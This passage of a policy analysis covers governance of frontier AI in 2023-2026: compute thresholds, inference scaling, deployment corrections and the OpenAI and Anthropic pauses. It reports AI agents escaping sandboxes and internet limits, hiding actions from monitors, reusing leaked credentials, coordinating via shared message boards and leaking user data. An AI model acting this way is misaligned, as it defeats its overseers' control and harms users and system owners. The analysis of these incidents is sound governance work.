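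Narayanan and Kapoor would see a much stronger case for slowing development if capable systems began to defeat serious attempts to control them. The escape of 20 September comes closest to meeting that condition, because it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its safeguards. But a configuration error made the escape possible, so it is weak evidence that an agent can defeat controls that work as designed.

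The claim that these events did little lasting damage is broadly right for the cases known so far, but it rests largely on investigations by the companies and testers involved. OpenAI took two months or more to notice several of its June incidents. Business Today mentions an allegation that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, a leak that would be hard to undo.

### Cases that depended on several agents

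Most of these incidents needed only one agent. The main exception is the German wiki, where a swarm of agents made the 15,000 edits. A single agent could in principle have made that many, but the damage came from many agents returning to the site for weeks.

AISI's runs are a partial exception. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. This is one of the few documented cases in which a model from one company benefited from the unauthorised work of a model from another. It required only a shared task and a place where both models could read and write, without shared weights or any agreement.

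Running more copies also makes single-agent incidents more frequent. If a company ran 30,000 agents and each finished ten tasks a day, they would trigger about 190 serious flags a day at Astra's rate in OpenAI's coding simulation. Most might be harmless, but someone would have to check them before the agents went on to other tasks.

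## From limits on training to limits on running, 2023 to 2026

Lawmakers based the first rules for advanced AI on the amount of computing used to train a model. Developers know that figure before release, but it is a poor predictor of how many copies will run or what they will be able to access. In 2026, as agents began to cause incidents, companies and some governments turned to limits on running models as well.

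### Why lawmakers counted training compute

For years, the most reliable way to make a model more capable was to train it with more computing power. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a technical report for the research organisation GovAI, the philosopher Toby Ord explains that this let policymakers use training compute as a stand-in for ability. They could pick out the few systems most likely to be dangerous without burdening the rest of the industry.

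The measure is also practical because a developer can calculate it from the number of chips and the hours they ran, and can estimate it before training starts. A model's abilities can be tested only once the model exists. Researchers have disagreed strongly about how useful compute thresholds are, but lawmakers had no workable alternative.

The European Union's AI Act classifies models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as general-purpose AI with "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties. In the United States, an executive order by President Biden required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53 uses the same figure, together with the company's revenue, to decide which developers must disclose how they handle risks. When Ord wrote in October 2025, the European and Californian thresholds were law, but the Biden order was no longer in force.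 Davidson estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below both American ones.

### What a training threshold leaves out

A training-compute threshold treats a model the same whether one copy runs or a million. Epoch AI's estimate for October 2025 implies that OpenAI's chips performed about 10²⁵ FLOP a day just to run models. That daily total roughly equals the EU's threshold for a single training run, but none of it counted toward the threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for tools or access, so it treats a chatbot and an agent that manages cloud servers the same if they share the same weights.

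Ord concentrates on another gap, which is that users can make a trained model more capable by using more inference. He cites research suggesting that ten times more inference can improve results as much as three to ten times more pre-training. Four such increases, or 10,000 times more inference, would match between 81 and 10,000 times more pre-training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, could then perform like one trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Ord uses 10²⁷ as his example.

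DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much extra computation at run time can improve a trained system. Its network can choose a move at once, or a search program can call the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead. Ord gives the same trained network a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search, far beyond any person. Under the standard rating formula, a player 2,130 points behind would win about one game in 200,000. But Go has clear rules and a clear winner, and extra inference helps less when answers are hard to check.

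A regulator can't simply add inference to the total, because the amount varies by task. Whether a model crosses the threshold would then depend on how someone uses it, which the developer may not know in advance.

The shift to inference affects other controls too. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips in one place, but its copies can run in many smaller data centres. Ord therefore expects monitoring of the largest sites, export controls on chips, and identity checks on cloud customers to become less effective. Stolen weights become less valuable to a thief who wants to run many copies, because the thief still has to pay for inference. The danger from someone who needs only a few answers, such as how to obtain a biological weapon, may increase, since more models could be capable enough to provide them.

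### The case for keeping the thresholds

Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon training thresholds. Heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. The gains from inference also tend to level off after a few tenfold increases, and going further takes research and engineering. Regulators can therefore still use a threshold as a first filter, as long as nobody treats a model below it as safe.

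He considers two changes. Lawmakers could add a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of inference, though this would make the rule less clear. Or they could rely more on tests of what a model can do when given a large inference budget. EU officials can already designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, which California's law doesn't allow. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU Act, developers should take inference into account. The European criteria for designation also include the number of users, which is the closest these laws come to counting copies.

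Tests of ability work only if someone runs them early enough. Developers can also use large amounts of inference to produce better training data, train a new model on it, and repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, by playing 25,000 games against itself with search and then training the network to choose the same moves without search. Ord warns that if language models improve like this inside a company, governments may know less about the best systems. A rule that applies only at release would then take effect late.

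### Deployment corrections

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked what a developer should do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. They expected tests before release to miss some problems, because a model is exposed to hostile users and unfamiliar systems only after release, and because users find ways to make it more capable. They adapted methods that companies use against computer intrusions and proposed a graded set of responses.

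| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | block known abusers, or serve only approved customers |
| Limit frequency | cap prompts, calls to other software, users or applications |
| Restrict abilities | filter output, shorten the model's context, limit how far it can act alone |
| Restrict uses | forbid high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools |
| Shut down | withdraw the model, cut its power or delete it |

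The limits on frequency come closest to controlling the number of copies. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, a cap that cuts an attacker from five attempts to two lowers the chance of at least one success from 83% to 51%. An attacker who waits or opens more accounts can still make the other three attempts, so the cap mainly gives defenders time.

One of their invented cases begins when a company raises its hourly cap on customers' prompts. This makes agents practical for the first time, and they become popular. Then reporters discover agents spreading propaganda against a small country's government, while a worldwide network of other agents breaks into computers to steal trade secrets about chips. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and tells customers and the authorities. It lifts the cap months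 later, after finding the culprits.

In the second case, people use a rival's leaked model to write attacks that defeat a company's filters. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers but decides that attackers could take over their accounts, so it withdraws its own model completely. A partial restriction works only if the company can still tell its safe users from the others.

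Withdrawing a model does more harm the longer it has been in use because, according to O'Brien and colleagues, more people come to depend on it and they use it for more sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products relied on either. Switching off a model that runs inside thousands of products could break them all at once and, in some industries, lead to deaths. The developer would lose money, and customers might move to a less careful competitor.

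They therefore recommend that developers prepare in advance. Contracts should allow sudden restrictions, essential customers should have a fallback system, and some limits should trigger automatically because automated systems can fail quickly. These preparations make a precautionary restriction less disruptive, so developers are more likely to impose one. They don't work for open-weight models, because the developers can't cut off access.

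The framework also assumes that the dangerous copies belong to customers. The hypothetical network of agents that steal resembles the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents in that attack were taking a test inside OpenAI, so a cap on customers' prompts would not have affected them.

### Limits before release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already covered models still in development. It requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability. For a model that reaches the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. These requirements depend on what the model can do, so extra inference can trigger them as easily as extra training, provided that the tests allow enough inference.

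The Critical level first mattered in August 2026. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level in hacking, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced the wider slowdown, which included two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (TIME, 2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable.

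On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Its *Path to Astra* defines this as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access. Unlike a FLOP threshold, this definition covers what a model can do when it runs with tools. But OpenAI wrote the definition, judges whether its own models meet it, and can change it. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

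### The September pause and how it ended

OpenAI's second pause explicitly covered running models as well as training them. After an agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, the company stopped that training run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held up better. According to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

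Beijing Business Today reported that the pause applied only to work inside OpenAI, while ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued. Millions of copies kept running for customers while the company stopped a much smaller number of internal ones. OpenAI based the limit on how capable the models were and whether they had tools, not on how many copies were running.

OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference, but did not announce this until 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The company says the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the incident on 20 September, while California's attorney general alleges five. Most of the difference is probably because OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, six days before work resumed.

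OpenAI had said it would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences by attacking them. It had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own settings. These let them escape, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents that should have been off limits. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It did not restart the training run in which the agent escaped, even though the reward in that run had correctly penalised the behaviour.

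The pause led to real repairs, but the company alone decided when they were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified this.

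### Public rules in 2026

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by restricting a model's access to the EU market or having it withdrawn. These powers are much stronger than a duty to report. But withdrawing a model from the market would not by itself stop copies that run only inside the company that made it.

In the United States, Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Illinois has adopted an audit law. Audits can cover how a company runs its models as well as how it trains them, but their value depends on what the auditors may see.

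In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November, he proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a limit on the pace of progress. He writes that the White House accord supports steps similar to the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has already begun to use.

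The proposal would apply earlier in a model's development than most existing rules. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and that regulators could block training, internal use or release. Amodei prefers limits based on a model's abilities over caps on computing power. Companies could not proceed with a model that crossed a set level of ability without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't say what the levels should be.

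His speed limit directly restricts what copies may do. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the whole speed-up came from the newest model, the company would work at half speed for 14 days and lose only a week of progress. The actual loss would be smaller, because staff could still use older models. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay progress by at most 30 to 45 days, and once the wait ended, the company could assign as many copies to the work as its chips allow.

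Anthropic has also put off pre-training its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety work is not ready. Smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The same article reports that, hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people.

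A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a shared ceiling that developers would not exceed until they could monitor their models better. One measure he proposed is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code as 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's score is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.69 to choosing between about two.

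This measure has the same weakness as a compute threshold. Later training or extra inference can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after pre-training. Developers also test on different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

Critics consider these plans too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but calls Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for the systems it is building. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

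Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed keeping the most dangerous models inside the laboratories. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), Anthropic itself says this would not remove the risk. The incidents of 2026 support this view, since most of the serious ones began in training or tests.

### Which measures take account of copies

| Measure | Status | What it governs | Number of copies |
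|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | law | developers' duties and, since August 2026, market access | user numbers can count towards designation |
| Biden's order | rescinded | reports on training | ignored |
| California's SB 53 | law | developers' disclosures | ignored |
| Deployment corrections | proposal | running for customers | limited indirectly, through caps on use |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | company rule | release, and development at the Critical level | ignored |
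| OpenAI's August pause | two weeks for reinforcement learning | training and some internal running | ignored |
| OpenAI's September pause | ended on 1 October | training, tests and internal running with tools | ignored |
| White House accord | voluntary | internal controls and audits | no limit reported |
| Amodei's five principles | proposal | training, internal use and release | no limit reported |
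| Anthropic's own delays | in effect | pre-training, and use of new models to build successors | no limit reported |
| Pachocki's ceiling | proposal | how capable models may become | ignored |

A cap on the number of copies would be easy to get around. In Dean's example, the same 1,000 chips could run 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 fast ones, so a company could meet the cap by running fewer copies at higher speed. A cap on the computing used to run models would cover both setups, but it would apply equally to a million people asking for recipes and a million agents searching for security flaws.

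The most important number in the July attack was how many agents could communicate with one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and the attack grew out of the 1,200 that found a common message board. A rule could limit how many agents may share a login, a file store or a message channel, and an inspector could check this without knowing what each agent was doing. The rule would work only if agents could not get past the barriers between them, and in OpenAI's tests that autumn, they still found ways to do so.
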